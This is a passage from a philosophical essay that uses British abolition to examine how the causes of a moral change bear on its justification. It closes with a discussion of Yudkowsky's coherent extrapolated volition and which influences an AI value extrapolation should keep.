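| Source of the planter's income | Good arguments he accepts, of 100 | Bad arguments he accepts, of 100 | Arguments he judges correctly, of 200 |
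|---|---|---|---|
| Slave estate | 10 | 1 | 109 |
| Brewery | 80 | 20 | 160 |
| Rival sugar company | 95 | 90 | 105 |

In both versions, his income stops depending on slavery, and he comes to condemn it after reading the same pamphlets. But the brewery removed his bias, while the sugar company replaced it with another that happens to favour the correct view of slavery. In that version, he judges slightly worse than he did as a slaveholder.

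The figures also show why people are impressed when someone changes his mind against his own interest. As a slaveholder, the planter was ten times as likely to accept a good argument as a bad one, so an argument that won him over was probably good. As a brewer, he is only four times as likely. However, his rejection of an argument used to be almost no evidence against it, because he rejected nearly everything, and now it is considerable evidence.

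Nobody can measure a real person's judgement in this way, but we can look for signs. We can give the convert a bad argument for his new opinion, such as a pamphlet claiming that slave-grown sugar poisons people, and see whether he notices. We can ask him what was wrong with his old replies to the abolitionists. If he owns the Indian shares, we can see how he responds to complaints from the company's labourers. We can make all these checks without first deciding whether slavery is wrong.

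Losing a stake in a question doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The inheritance gives the brewer a chance to judge fairly, but he may instead stop caring about the estates and agree with whoever spoke last.

### Why people adopted a view and why they keep it

What first led someone to a view may have nothing to do with why they hold it now. The spiteful merchant had a better basis for his belief once he had read the surgeon's account. The reverse can happen to an abolitionist who formed his opinion at twenty-five after months of reading testimony. At sixty he has built his reputation, friendships and seat in Parliament on it, and he no longer reads his opponents. He may still remember his old reasons, but his confidence is now weak evidence that he is right, because he would be just as confident if someone had refuted them.

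In a society, the people who adopted a view and those who hold it now are usually different people. The sugar market of 1807 can't be what makes people in Bristol condemn slavery today. Anyone who wants to debunk their opinion has to explain why they keep it, and many of them probably keep it because they learned it as children and have never met anyone who disagrees. People can learn false views this way as easily as true ones, but a view learned by imitation can be as well founded as the original. Whether this one is well founded depends on how well the first people to condemn slavery judged.

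### One cause among several

Suppose a woman in Leeds opposes slavery. She has read a surgeon's account of the slave ships, and everyone in her chapel opposes slavery too. Either would have been enough to convince her. If the account is among her reasons, her belief has a good basis, even though she would have held it without reading about the ships. The basis would be much weaker if the chapel's influence were the only cause. To debunk her belief, a sceptic therefore has to show that the account played no part in it, not just that the chapel's influence would have been enough.

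Her opinion is much weaker evidence for other people, though. She would have come to condemn the slave trade through her chapel whatever the surgeon had reported, so an outsider learns almost nothing about the trade from her condemnation.

Often neither cause would have been enough alone. The planter needed both the brewery and the pamphlets.

### Falling profits or rising ones

The best-known economic explanation of abolition comes from *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), by the historian Eric Williams. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Williams held that American independence began an irreversible decline in Britain's Caribbean colonies. The planters had poor soil, heavy debts and inefficient labour, and a protected British market encouraged them to grow too much sugar. Williams admired the abolitionists' propaganda, but thought that overproduction explained both the 1807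 and 1833 acts.

Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) with figures for British overseas trade, a measure Williams had also used. West Indian trade with England grew sharply between the early 1780s and the end of the century. The islands' share of all British trade peaked in the early nineteenth century, and its long decline began well after Parliament had cut off the supply of new captives. Abolition may therefore have partly caused the decline. David Eltis, the other historian the essay reviews, argues that plantation slavery became most valuable to the Atlantic economy only after 1807.

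Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that most specialists no longer accept the crudest version of Williams's theory, though they still argue about the rest. He knows of no case in the Americas in which slaveholders gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. But the reviewer of Drescher's work supports Williams on one point, noting that Drescher did not explain why so many people at the time thought the West Indies were in decline. Members of Parliament act on what they believe their interests to be, so a mistaken belief in decline could have influenced votes in 1807. Drescher, in *Eric Williams*, credits Williams with making it impossible to write about abolition as an isolated moral act.

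Even if Williams was right about profits, his theory would not show what kind of cause they were. A member who had sold his West Indian investments might have read the testimony fairly for the first time, like the brewer. Another might have moved his money into a rival trade and welcomed any argument that hurt the planters. A third might have voted to reduce the supply of sugar without changing his mind about slavery.

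If Drescher is right, falling profits did not turn Britain against the slave trade in 1807, but this doesn't show that the change had a better cause. Even if the trade was flourishing, most of the people who opposed it had no plantations to lose, so they were not necessarily judging against their own interests. Drescher's later work emphasises how many opponents there were. He claims that two-thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed the first petition against the trade in December 1787, and in 1833 almost 1.5 million people petitioned for emancipation. The reviewer complains that he says little about the local activists who organised the meetings and collected the signatures. Without that information, we can't tell how many signatories had thought about the matter for themselves.

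*Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, an online essay, gives economics and technology most of the credit for moral progress. A reader commenting on it suggests a compromise in which economic conditions limit which moral views people can act on, and ideas affect what they do within those limits. On this model, a change in profits could explain why a law passed in a particular year without explaining why anyone wanted it.

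### The political uses of abolition

Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) links the rise of the movement against slavery to the American Revolution. People had felt moral unease about slavery since ancient times but had rarely organised against it. In their quarrel with Parliament, the colonists appealed to natural rights, and Quakers such as the pamphleteer Anthony Benezet asked why slaves had none. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. According to Brown's account on 80,000 Hours, neither side was proposing to free anyone. But by blaming each other, they made slavery look like a choice and made opposition to it a sign of virtue.

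The wish to embarrass an opponent can motivate false charges as easily as true ones, and British writers would have seized on any vice the colonists seemed to have. But the quarrel also weakened the assumption that slavery was simply how the world worked, which had kept many people from asking whether it was defensible. To that extent, the quarrel removed a bias. One event can contain different kinds of causes, so we have to classify its effects separately.

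Opposing slavery also required little sacrifice at first. Brown imagines a canvasser in Nottingham asking people whether they are for or against slavery, when hardly anyone there would lose anything by signing against it. Taxpayers later compensated the slaveholders with £20 million, and Britain spent about £12 million more on suppressing the international slave trade, which Eltis thinks was against its economic interest. Yet by 1850 Britain was also importing cheap sugar from slave plantations in Cuba and Brazil. National pride may explain this mixed record better than principle or greed. Such pride could also distort judgement, and Brown notes that Europeans later used their record against slavery as an excuse for colonising Africa.

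Few abolitionists had only one motive. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important person in the English movement, was in his early twenties and hoped to make his name through the cause. Brown doesn't think this made him insincere, because people bring their ambitions and friendships to whatever they do. Clarkson's ambition could explain why he chose this cause over others without explaining why he thought slavery was wrong.

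Brown likewise thinks that the public often holds a moral view for years without acting on it, and says that he himself eats meat although he finds it indefensible. If many Britons already thought slavery wrong in 1770, the politics of the next two decades explains why they began to act, and someone who wants to debunk their belief has to look for its causes elsewhere. The ministry that came to power in 1806 and the wider franchise of 1832 have even less to do with why people held the belief. They help explain when Parliament passed its laws, but neither came about because of slavery.

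### What contingency shows

Brown doubts that slavery would have disappeared by itself as economies developed. On 80,000 Hours he called the abolitions of the nineteenth century "very unlikely" from the standpoint of the eighteenth. He is more cautious in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, where he denies that abolition was inevitable but does not call it unlikely or highly contingent. He thinks the improbable part was the start of a movement, and that some kind of legislation became much more likely once one existed.

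The notes to the podcast episode, also from 80,000 Hours, argue that if abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements to abolish slavery, but only one lasting movement has ever arisen. This counts against the idea that people will eventually see that slavery is wrong whatever their circumstances, but it counts less against the idea that a movement will arise wherever there is cheap printing, wide literacy and an elected parliament, because that combination was itself rare. After 1815 Britain also pressed other countries to end their slave trades, so we can't know what they would have done unprompted.

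If abolition did depend on luck, whether that should worry us depends on what was left to chance. Brown remarks that Clarkson might have died of smallpox at six. If the public had then never heard some of the testimony, people would have known less, but that doesn't discredit those who did hear it. It is more troubling if chance determined how people judged the same testimony. British writers attacked slavery partly because the rebellious colonists practised it. If the colonists had been abolitionists, some of those writers might have read the same surgeons' accounts and sided with the planters.

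Being inevitable does not make a moral change more trustworthy. For most of recorded history, societies accepted some form of slavery. Even if the self-interest of powerful people made this acceptance inevitable, that gives us no reason to agree with those societies.

The history also weakens Huemer's argument that so many liberal changes need a common explanation in moral truth. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the campaign for women's rights came directly out of the campaign against slavery, and that revulsion at whipping slaves helped turn opinion against flogging in the Royal Navy. If one reform made the next more likely, a single lucky start could have set off the whole series, so it is less remarkable that several reforms went in the same direction.

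### Whether people reasoned their way to better views

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if we knew that most people turned against slavery because they reasoned about it. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue in *A Better Ape* (2022) that reasoning has played a large part in moral progress. Their model centres on "consistency reasoning", which means removing inconsistencies. Hopster also relies on this process.

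Consistency alone does not guarantee improvement, so Kumar and Campbell add a condition about facts. In their model, change starts when new evidence gives people more accurate beliefs about what the members of another group are like and the harm that group suffers. Consistent reasoning then tends to lead people to include the group's members and treat them as equals.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examine this model because they consider it the most developed of its kind. They conclude that nobody knows whether moral reasoning directly causes moral progress, meaning that enough people reason their way to better views to change society's opinion. They leave open the possibility that reasoning is an indirect cause, where a few people reason and the rest copy them.

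Kumar and Campbell cite, as general evidence, three studies in which people judged trolley dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them. In one, by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, people were more likely to give the same rating to pushing someone in front of a trolley and to diverting the trolley if they read about the push first. Kumar and Campbell take this as a sign that people were making their judgements consistent. Rehren and Blunden reply that none of the studies tested for consistency reasoning, that psychologists have other explanations of the effect, and that results about trolleys may not carry over to questions of equality. The effect was also small, about half a point on a seven-point scale, which is much less than the change from thinking slavery just to thinking it unjust.

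Small changes could add up to a large one, but only if people reason about moral questions fairly often and the changes last. Rehren and Blunden know of no research that establishes either. They also cite a review of experiments that encouraged people to reflect or made reflection harder. In most of these experiments, this had no significant effect on moral judgement.

Other evidence comes from historical cases, including abolition. Kumar and Campbell argue that people's factual beliefs improved, that this led to better moral beliefs, and that consistency reasoning best explains the connection. Rehren and Blunden find unsupported assumptions throughout:

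- **Access and belief.** The historical evidence mostly concerns what people could have learned, and they may not have learned it. The internet has put far more scientific information within reach, but average scientific knowledge has barely moved.
- **Populations and individuals.** Reasoning happens in individuals, so the people who learned the facts must be the people who changed their moral views. If 40 of 100 townspeople learn about the slave ships and 40 come to condemn the trade, these could be the same 40 people or two groups with nobody in common.
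- **Order.** The facts have to come first. People who already sympathise with a group may seek out information about it.
- **Shared causes.** Something else may produce both changes. Phones in breast pockets might go with lung cancer because smokers fill their other pockets with cigarettes. Here the shared cause might be education, personality, social pressure or prosperity.
- **The connecting process.** Facts about suffering may change people's views through sympathy or guilt. Contact between groups seems to reduce prejudice mainly by easing anxiety and increasing empathy, with knowledge playing a smaller part.

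Rehren and Blunden consider the historical argument unworkable for now, because nobody has the measurements it needs for any past case. They think better psychological studies could still test the general claim.

Their criticism doesn't support the opposite conclusion, that people changed their minds for bad reasons. Some of the rival causes may have helped people judge well. Prosperity, for example, might remove bias by letting people worry less about themselves and take more interest in others. Debunking explanations also need the same kinds of evidence. Nobody has the data to support the claim that national pride turned Britons against slavery, which would also have to show that the people who felt this pride were the ones who changed their minds, that the pride came first, and that nothing else caused both.

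### How much follows while the causes are in dispute

While several explanations remain possible, the British public's agreement should be given a weight between what it would deserve under the best explanation and under the worst. The history narrows this range a little. Testimony about the slave ships reached a large public, so evidence could have persuaded people. The movement also began when the trade was flourishing, so falling profits are unlikely to have been the only cause. But signing a petition required no sacrifice from most people, and opposing slavery let them think well of their nation, so the 1.5 million signatures of 1833 are weaker evidence that slavery was wrong than they may seem.

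The case against slavery does not depend on knowing why people came to accept it. Uncertainty about causes matters more for a view whose supporters can say little for it except that decent people now hold it, because we can't judge how much their agreement supports the view without knowing what led them to it.

More historical research may not settle the matter, because no one recorded what most petitioners were thinking when they signed. Someone who holds such a view today can more easily examine her own thinking. Like the brewer, she can check whether she notices bad arguments for her own side, and whether she would still find the good ones convincing if holding the view went against her interests.

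## Judging a moral change by the process that produced it

People usually judge whether a society's morals have improved by comparing its past views with their own. By that measure, almost any history looks like progress. British opinion on slavery was far from ours in 1740, closer in 1807 and closer still in 1833. But if opinion had moved in another direction, people looking back would hold the views it had reached, and they would also see past opinion moving closer to their own.

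Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whither Moral Progress?*, compares this to a random walk, a path in which each step is random. Suppose a society's opinion is a point on a line, and at each step a coin toss moves it one unit to the left or right. If the point is at distance *d* from where it started, its squared distance after the next step will be either (*d* + 1)² or (*d* − 1)². The average of these is *d*² + 1, so each step adds 1 to the average squared distance. The square root of that average, called the root-mean-square distance, gives a typical distance of 5 after 25 steps and 10 after 100.

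The same figures apply when we look back. The walk was typically 10 units from its present position a hundred steps ago and 5 units away twenty-five steps ago. On a chart, opinion seems to be closing in on the truth, though only coin tosses moved it. Someone who drew the chart twenty-five steps ago would have seen opinion closing in on her own views, which were typically 5 units from ours.

Yudkowsky mocks the habit of extending such a chart and concluding that the future will differ even less from the present than the present does. In the example, opinion will typically be 5 units away again after another twenty-five steps, and anyone still measuring from today's position would call that a decline. Moral opinion may not move by chance, but the gap between past and present would narrow in this way even if it did, so the narrowing is no evidence that anything better than chance was at work.

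Admitting that we could be wrong doesn't rule out that past moral changes were random. Yudkowsky is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees and can easily imagine a later civilisation that counts them as people and condemns us for how we treated them, so he doesn't think his own morality is perfect. Another reply is to define progress as something specific, such as the spread of democracy. Progress is then no longer measured against our own position, but someone has to defend the definition, and it remains puzzling how people who had no ideal of democracy came to adopt one. Yudkowsky asks for evidence that moral change has a direction, and for an account of what gives it that direction.

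One of his readers suggests counting reversals, since a random walk should turn back more often than a process that moves in a consistent direction. Few reversals might reveal a direction, but a society can also become steadily crueller. To know whether the direction is good, we need to know something about the changes besides where they led.

### Learning as a sign of improvement

Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes looking at how a moral change came about. She argues that if a society changed its norms through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new norms are better, and we don't have to assume first that they are. Anderson is a pragmatist, and pragmatists test ideas by what happens when people act on them.

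In *Vindicating universalism*, Blunden and Lane (2024) compare her approach with medicine. A doctor could try to show that a drug works by pointing to patients who recovered after taking it, but he might have picked only those patients, or they might have recovered anyway. A double-blind trial would support his claim better. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so their hopes can't affect the result, and we can trust the trial before we know its outcome.

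A simple calculation shows how this could avoid the problem of the random walk. Suppose a society answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions by a method that gets 60 of them right. It then answers them again by a method that is right 80 per cent of the time, and the errors of the two methods are unrelated. The second method will correct 32 of the 40 wrong answers and spoil 12 of the 60 right ones. So 44 answers change, and 32 of those changes, or about 73 per cent, are improvements. We can know this without knowing which 32 they are. If the second method had been no better than the first, it would have corrected 24 answers and spoiled 24, so a changed answer would be as likely to be worse as better.

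To use this argument, we need a reason to think the later method was better, and the reason can't be that we like its answers. Anderson offers two. A society may have reduced the biases of the people making the judgement, or it may have tried a new way of living and found out what it was like.

### Contention by the people left out

In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a podcast from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson describes moral inquiry as an attempt to find principles that everyone could accept. Philosophers can't do this alone, because what other people can accept is partly a question of fact. Powerful people are easily misled about it, because they can force others to go along with rules that suit them and then mistake their compliance for agreement.

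Anderson's example is the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who argued for equal rights for women and for the abolition of slavery. He wanted women to have their rights at once. He also thought that slavery violated the rights of slaves, but he proposed to free them so gradually that most people born into slavery in his day would have remained slaves for decades. He feared that immediate emancipation would wreck the economy and ruin the slaveholders. Anderson concludes that he was biased, because he accepted a very long delay for African slaves but none for white women.

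Anderson's remedy is what she calls contention. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she includes argument, litigation, protest and revolution under this term. British abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. Enslaved people published accounts of their lives, broke tools, left plantations without a pass and escaped. On the podcast, Anderson treats each act of resistance as an enslaved person's declaration that they did not accept slavery.

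Some of this resistance was also evidence against American slaveholders' claim, made at length in print, that slaves were happier and better treated than wage workers in the North. Slaves kept escaping to the North, and Anderson points out that no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved.

Contention can change the moral views of people whom reflection has not moved. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells a case from one of Anderson's lectures. John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace", was deeply religious and had no scruples about the slave trade. He came to look back on it with horror only after the abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

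### Free labour as an experiment

Anderson's second method, which she calls experiments in living, applies once a society has begun to change. Abolition meant that nobody could own the freed people, but it left open what others could force them to do. Someone could condemn slavery and still think that former slaves should have to sign yearly contracts with their old owners, or that the police should arrest them for leaving the estate.

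In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson studies the labour systems that replaced slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In all three, freed people disputed the terms they were expected to work under. She argues that they helped change others' understanding of freedom and partly corrected racist beliefs about black people. They also ended up with more freedom than they would have had if white abolitionists had designed the new systems from their own moral arguments.

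This is the better of her two cases for showing that people learned something. A campaign against slavery could succeed merely by wearing its opponents down. But many abolitionists already agreed that slavery was wrong, so when disputes over wages and land changed their idea of freedom, they learned something that wasn't already in their principles. The lesson was incomplete, however. Anderson claims only that the new systems were freer than the alternative, and in the American South freed people's descendants lived under legal segregation well into the twentieth century.

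### How little the usual arguments achieved

Anderson thinks such methods are necessary because the usual methods of moral philosophy did little to change slaveholders' minds. White abolitionists in the United States appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Most slaveholders were Christians and accepted both principles, but denied that either had the consequences abolitionists claimed. A slaveholder could say that if he were a slave, he would want a kind master, just as a father can say that if he were a child, he would want a firm parent.

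For the same reason, asking slaveholders to imagine changing places with their slaves achieved little. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium does not clearly favour the abolitionists either, because many abolitionists shared some of the slaveholders' racist assumptions and their belief in the authority of the Bible, which seems to permit slavery.

These examples show only that many slaveholders could resist good arguments. Slaveholders had more to lose from abolition than anyone else, so they are a poor guide to how most people respond to an argument about slavery. The Golden Rule might have persuaded a Northern shopkeeper. America is also only one case, and the British campaign, which Anderson studies elsewhere, relied heavily on argument and testimony.

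Slaveholders in the American South illustrate the problem with judging a society by how much its members argue. They argued at great length, had read their opponents and had answers ready. Judged only by the number of its books and debates, the South might have looked like a society engaged in serious moral inquiry.

### Whether "bias" is a neutral word

Anderson's argument would be circular if she could identify a bias only by already knowing that slavery was wrong. Blunden and Lane sympathise with her approach and with the similar one of Philip Kitcher, another pragmatist, but they think her argument is circular in a less obvious way. Anderson and Kitcher both want moral inquiry to give equal weight to the perspectives of everyone affected. Blunden and Lane reply that this assumes moral universalism, the view that all human beings have equal moral status simply because they are human. They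 quote Anderson's remark that the key to moral insight is "receptiveness to others in their full humanity".

Someone who rejects universalism has no reason to see the exclusion of slaves as a bias. A planter might compare it to leaving children out of a debate on schooling. Universalism is fairly new. Blunden and Lane cite the historian Siep Stuurman, who writes that for most of history people took the inferiority of strangers to be self-evident. A recent international survey found that support for universalism still varies widely. If moral progress is whatever emerges when people treat one another as equals, we can't use that test to show that starting to treat one another as equals was progress.

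This problem is smaller in medicine. A manufacturer who hopes a drug works and a rival who hopes it doesn't can agree that patients should survive and that a trial with fewer deaths is a success. The planter and the abolitionist disagreed about whose suffering mattered, which is more like disagreeing about whether to count the deaths.

The objection does not affect all of Anderson's evidence. The slaveholders who said that their slaves were content were making a factual claim about what other people felt. Anyone who makes such a claim has to care whether it is true, and must admit that those people know something about it. The escapes to the North therefore count against the claim without any premise about equality, just as workhorses repeatedly jumping a fence would count against a claim that they were content.

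Planters could fall back on the view that what slaves wanted didn't matter. Contention doesn't refute that view, but it forces them to state it openly. A planter who has to say "they hate it, and that doesn't matter" may lose the support of people who were willing to believe that slaves were happy. He may also find the view harder to accept himself, particularly if he has always thought of himself as kind.

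The case against Condorcet is weaker. He said that slavery and the subjection of women both violated people's rights, which gives some support to Anderson's claim that his two proposals were inconsistent. But he also expected emancipation to cause an economic collapse, and nobody expected that from letting women vote. If he was right about the economy, he had a reason to treat the two cases differently. Calling him biased requires the moral judgement, surely correct, that the slaveholders' fortunes could not justify decades of slavery for other people.

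We can sometimes detect a bias by the standards of the person who has it. Where we can't, calling something a bias already assumes part of the moral conclusion. If most people now accept that part, Anderson's method can still help them with questions that universalism leaves open, such as how much freedom a labour contract should allow. But they can't use it to show a committed opponent of universalism that he is wrong.

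### Who decides that an experiment succeeded

The free-labour systems in the Caribbean had no agreed purpose. Planters wanted sugar, but Jamaica's output fell steeply after emancipation, partly because many freed people preferred to farm their own plots. Free labour was failing if judged by exports, but a family that had left the estate to grow its own food could see the same fall in output as a sign of success.

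Even supporters of emancipation had their own idea of how freed people should live. According to *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020), slaveholders told the British public that slaves were a contented peasantry, while abolitionists hoped that freed people would become peasants. In these debates, "peasants" did not mean smallholders or tenant farmers. Abolitionists who pictured a loyal plantation workforce would have been disappointed by people who used their freedom to leave.

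Anderson says that systematic biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone affected helps set up the experiment and interpret it. This prevents planters from announcing the result on their own. But the approach again relies on universalism, and it includes no way to resolve disagreements among the participants. Freed people wanted land, planters wanted workers, and British consumers wanted cheap sugar. The consumers would win a simple vote because they far outnumbered the freed people.

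We could instead look at what people do when they are free to choose. Slaves ran north and free workers did not run south, and people could learn from this without agreeing on a theory of justice. Such evidence shows which arrangement people prefer to live under, which is not always the fairer one. Conscripts desert even from an army defending their country, and few civilians ask to take their place, but this is not enough to conclude that conscription is always unjust. To judge whether an arrangement is just, we also need a view of what people may demand of one another. Flight does, however, rule out the claim that those who flee are gladly giving what is demanded of them.

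Another difficulty is that an experiment can, over time, change the standards by which people judge it. A generation raised under a new system may approve of it only because it is familiar. Slavery lasted for centuries in societies whose free members were used to it, which is why it matters that the enslaved did not get used to it in the same way and kept resisting.

### Good methods and bad results

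A good process can produce a bad result. In the calculation above, 12 of the 44 changes were for the worse even though the second method was much better than the first. Anderson accepts that the conclusions people draw after correcting for bias are not necessarily true. She says only that we should have more confidence in them, as we do in the results of blind trials.

Nor does a bad process rule out an improvement, so learning is a sign of moral progress and can't be the definition of it.

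It is also hard to predict which movements will teach people something. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), Anderson credits the British abolitionists with inventing the modern social movement, with its local chapters, petitions, slogans and reports on how legislators voted. Cushing replies that the National Rifle Association now uses the same methods. Anderson agrees that social movements are not inherently progressive, either in what they demand or in how they affect people's judgement. She suggests that one way to tell which movements are likely to lead to learning is to ask whether they correct the moral biases of the powerful.

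Anderson's test depends on who counts as powerful, and movements of every kind present themselves as the weaker side. Defenders of slavery in the American South complained of domination by the North. Their complaint had some basis, since the North's population and wealth were growing, but inside the South they held nearly all the power. Someone applying the test has to decide which of these power relationships matters.

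The test also can't cover everyone who might be wronged. If the oppressed always had to take part in the struggle, there could be no moral progress in the treatment of infants or animals. Yet Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and limited the working hours of children in textile mills in 1833. Neither law required a revolt by those it protected. Contention by the excluded seems to be a powerful way to correct a bias, but when they can't contend, someone else has to notice it.

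### What need a practice answers

One can also judge a moral practice by what it is for. In *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, Queloz (2018) defends histories that explain a practice by the need it met. He applies them to concepts, values and customs, which can serve people's purposes well or badly even though they are not true or false in the way that beliefs are. If a practice still meets the need that gave rise to it, people have a reason to keep it.

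His examples include the philosopher Bernard Williams's account of truthfulness. Williams imagines a simplified society whose members need to share information because each can observe only some of what matters to all. Someone on a hill, for example, can see a storm that people in the valley can't. The members will do better if each takes care to get things right and reports honestly what they see. But if they valued honesty only as a means to their own ends, they would lie whenever lying served those ends, so the arrangement is stable only if they come to value honesty for its own sake.

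An account of this kind can give reasons to keep a practice, reasons to drop it, or neither. Queloz calls a practice "rationally contingent" when its history provides no reason to prefer it to the alternatives, and he doesn't think people must then abandon it. The colour that mourners wear is a harmless example.

He treats practices differently if they claim authority because of how they began. Catholic bishops, for instance, claim an authority handed down from the Apostles, so a break in that succession would undermine their claim. Some defenders of liberalism say that it emerged through the spread of reason. To the extent that they rest its authority on this history, evidence that it spread by other means would undermine that authority. Someone who condemns slavery because of what it does to people makes no such claim about history, so evidence about how their view arose would not undermine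 it in this way.

The philosopher Nicholas Smyth objects that the need morality arose to meet may no longer exist. Kitcher explains morality by the problems of groups of 50 to 150 people, who were likely to meet again and so had good reason to stay on good terms. That reason is much weaker in a city of millions. Richard Joyce's explanation relies on groups so fragile and short of resources that a few selfish members could have destroyed them, which is not true of most modern societies. If those conditions have gone, we can't conclude that morality still serves its original purpose. Smyth adds that any conditions general enough to hold today will be too general to explain why morality arose.

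Queloz has two replies. One is to describe the situation so generally that it applies to the present as well as the past. Williams's simplified society is a model, not a picture of prehistory, and it can be a model of our own society if we too depend on information from others. The other is to derive the need from more basic needs that we can expect humans to have anyway. Queloz adds that the old conditions may survive in part of a society, such as the family, even if they have disappeared elsewhere.

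These replies work well for truthfulness, since it is hard to imagine people who don't depend on information from others. They are less useful for choosing between rival moral views. Every society needs some way to get people to work together, but slavery and wage labour are both ways of doing that. A more general need is more likely to have lasted, but less likely to favour one practice over another.

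A need can also last without justifying the practice that meets it. Planters needed workers who could not leave, and many employers would still find such workers useful. Slavery passes Smyth's test to that extent, but that doesn't vindicate it. Testini (2024), in *How far can genealogies affect the space of reasons?*, quotes a similar case from Queloz and Damian Cueni: the concept of chastity may serve a need to restrain women's sexual behaviour, and people who don't share that need have no reason to keep the concept. To judge a practice by its purpose, we therefore have to decide which needs deserve to be met, and whose, and a planter and a slave would have disagreed about that too.

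Blunden and Lane use a functional history to fill the gap they found in Anderson's method. They argue that universalist norms help large groups of strangers cooperate, and do so best when people follow them out of conviction, much as honesty works best among people who value it. They mean this to give universalists confidence in their view, not to prove it true. They acknowledge that people have often managed without universalism. The Atlantic slave trade joined investors, insurers, captains and planters on three continents, many of whom never met, so large-scale cooperation evidently did not require all of them to think that every human being mattered equally.

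### Justifying a practice and excusing the people who followed it

In an honour culture, a man has to show that he will answer an insult with violence. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argue that such cultures arise where property is easy to steal, as sheep and cattle are, and no reliable authority protects it, because a reputation for violence deters thieves. A herder who ignores an insult may seem likely to ignore the loss of a few sheep too. The explanation fits many traditional herding societies and some poor city neighbourhoods today.

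Testini takes this example from Victor Kumar. The code of honour served people's need for safety, which nearly everyone shares. So its history seems to vindicate the practice, at least where there are no effective courts. Elsewhere the practice no longer serves its original purpose, which is the problem Smyth described.

Testini argues that such a history can support two conclusions. It can justify the practice by showing that people had good reason to live by it, or it can excuse the people by showing that they were less to blame, or not to blame at all, for doing something wrong. A nurse who breaks a patient's rib while restarting his heart has a justification. If she gives him the wrong drug because the pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, she has only an excuse. In the case of honour, the excuse would be moral ignorance. People for whom retaliation worked, and who had never seen another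 way of keeping safe, could hardly be expected to see what was wrong with it.

This affects whether the decline of honour cultures was moral progress. If the code was justified where there were no courts, people who gave it up when courts arrived were adapting to new circumstances, not necessarily correcting a mistake. If it was only excusable, they or their grandparents had been wrong, and the change improved their moral views. Nisbett and Cohen's whole account of the causes is compatible with both interpretations.

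The better interpretation may depend on whether we are judging a person or the code. A herder might have lost his flock if he gave up retaliation while his neighbours kept to it, and that danger at least partly justifies his retaliating. It is a weaker defence of the code, because each man needed a fierce reputation partly to protect himself from the others, and all of them might have been safer if they could have given up retaliation together.

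Slavery doesn't have even this much of a justification. No planter needed slaves to keep himself safe, and most could have made a living in other ways. An excuse is more plausible for some of those who accepted it. The merchant's son in Bristol in 1740 had heard only one side, and we might blame him less than we would blame someone who defended the slave trade today. Newton's excuse is weaker because, although nobody in England had organised a campaign against the trade when he was a captain, the captives on his ship were already resisting it.

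## Which influences an extrapolation of human values should keep

A machine built in 1740 to act on British moral opinion would have protected the slave trade. To avoid a similar mistake today, some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) propose guiding a powerful AI by what people would value if they knew more and had thought harder, instead of by what people value now. They call working out those values "extrapolation".

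Anyone who designs an extrapolation has to decide which of the influences that change moral views to include. Evidence and argument are obvious candidates. The choice is harder for influences such as the inheritance that freed the planter to think honestly about slavery, or the fashion for snuffboxes with a picture of a kneeling slave.

### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky (2004) offered it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a provisional account of what a superintelligent AI should aim for. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

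CEV extends this idea to everything that humanity wants. Its definition has eight clauses:

1. "Knew more." The AI works out what people would want if they had the relevant facts, as with Fred and the boxes.
2. "Thought faster." It works out what they would prefer after longer or cleverer thought. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week.
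3. "Were more the people we wished we were." Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. The killing is then no part of his volition.
4. "Had grown up farther together." The AI models people as they would influence one another, not as each would think alone in a padded cell.
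5. The extrapolation should converge. Where humanity's future depends on choices that could go either way, the AI leaves the options open.
6. People's wishes should cohere, meaning that they reinforce one another. This is not majority voting, since a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60 per cent.
7. The AI takes into account only those desires that people would want it to take into account.
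8. The procedure can rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want.

Yudkowsky thinks moral opinion has improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he wants the extrapolation to continue that improvement. He wants it to reveal which ordinary practices people would come to see as crimes, as they did with slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

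Some readers asked him why anyone should care about extrapolated wishes. He replied that whatever they would rather care about, there is a physical explanation of why they say so, and that this "does not devalue" what they care about. He is right, but his point applies equally to the merchant who condemned slavery for good reasons and the one who condemned it out of spite, and it doesn't show that their opinions deserve the same weight.

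Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky does distinguish between the causes that change people's minds. He writes that the AI should model how people influence one another, partly so that the result includes social forces "contributing to niceness". He adds that the extrapolation may exclude some of the ways ideas spread as "not worth extrapolating". For example, the AI need not find out which trash-talk television show people would like best. But he says little about how to tell which forces make people nicer.

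### Leaving the history out

Someone who thinks a view's origin has no bearing on its justification could design a simpler procedure, which I'll call plain extrapolation because it has no standard name.

An extrapolation of human values would start with people's current values, whatever led to them. It would then give people accurate information, correct their mistakes in reasoning, and let them think for longer. It would act on the views they ended up with.

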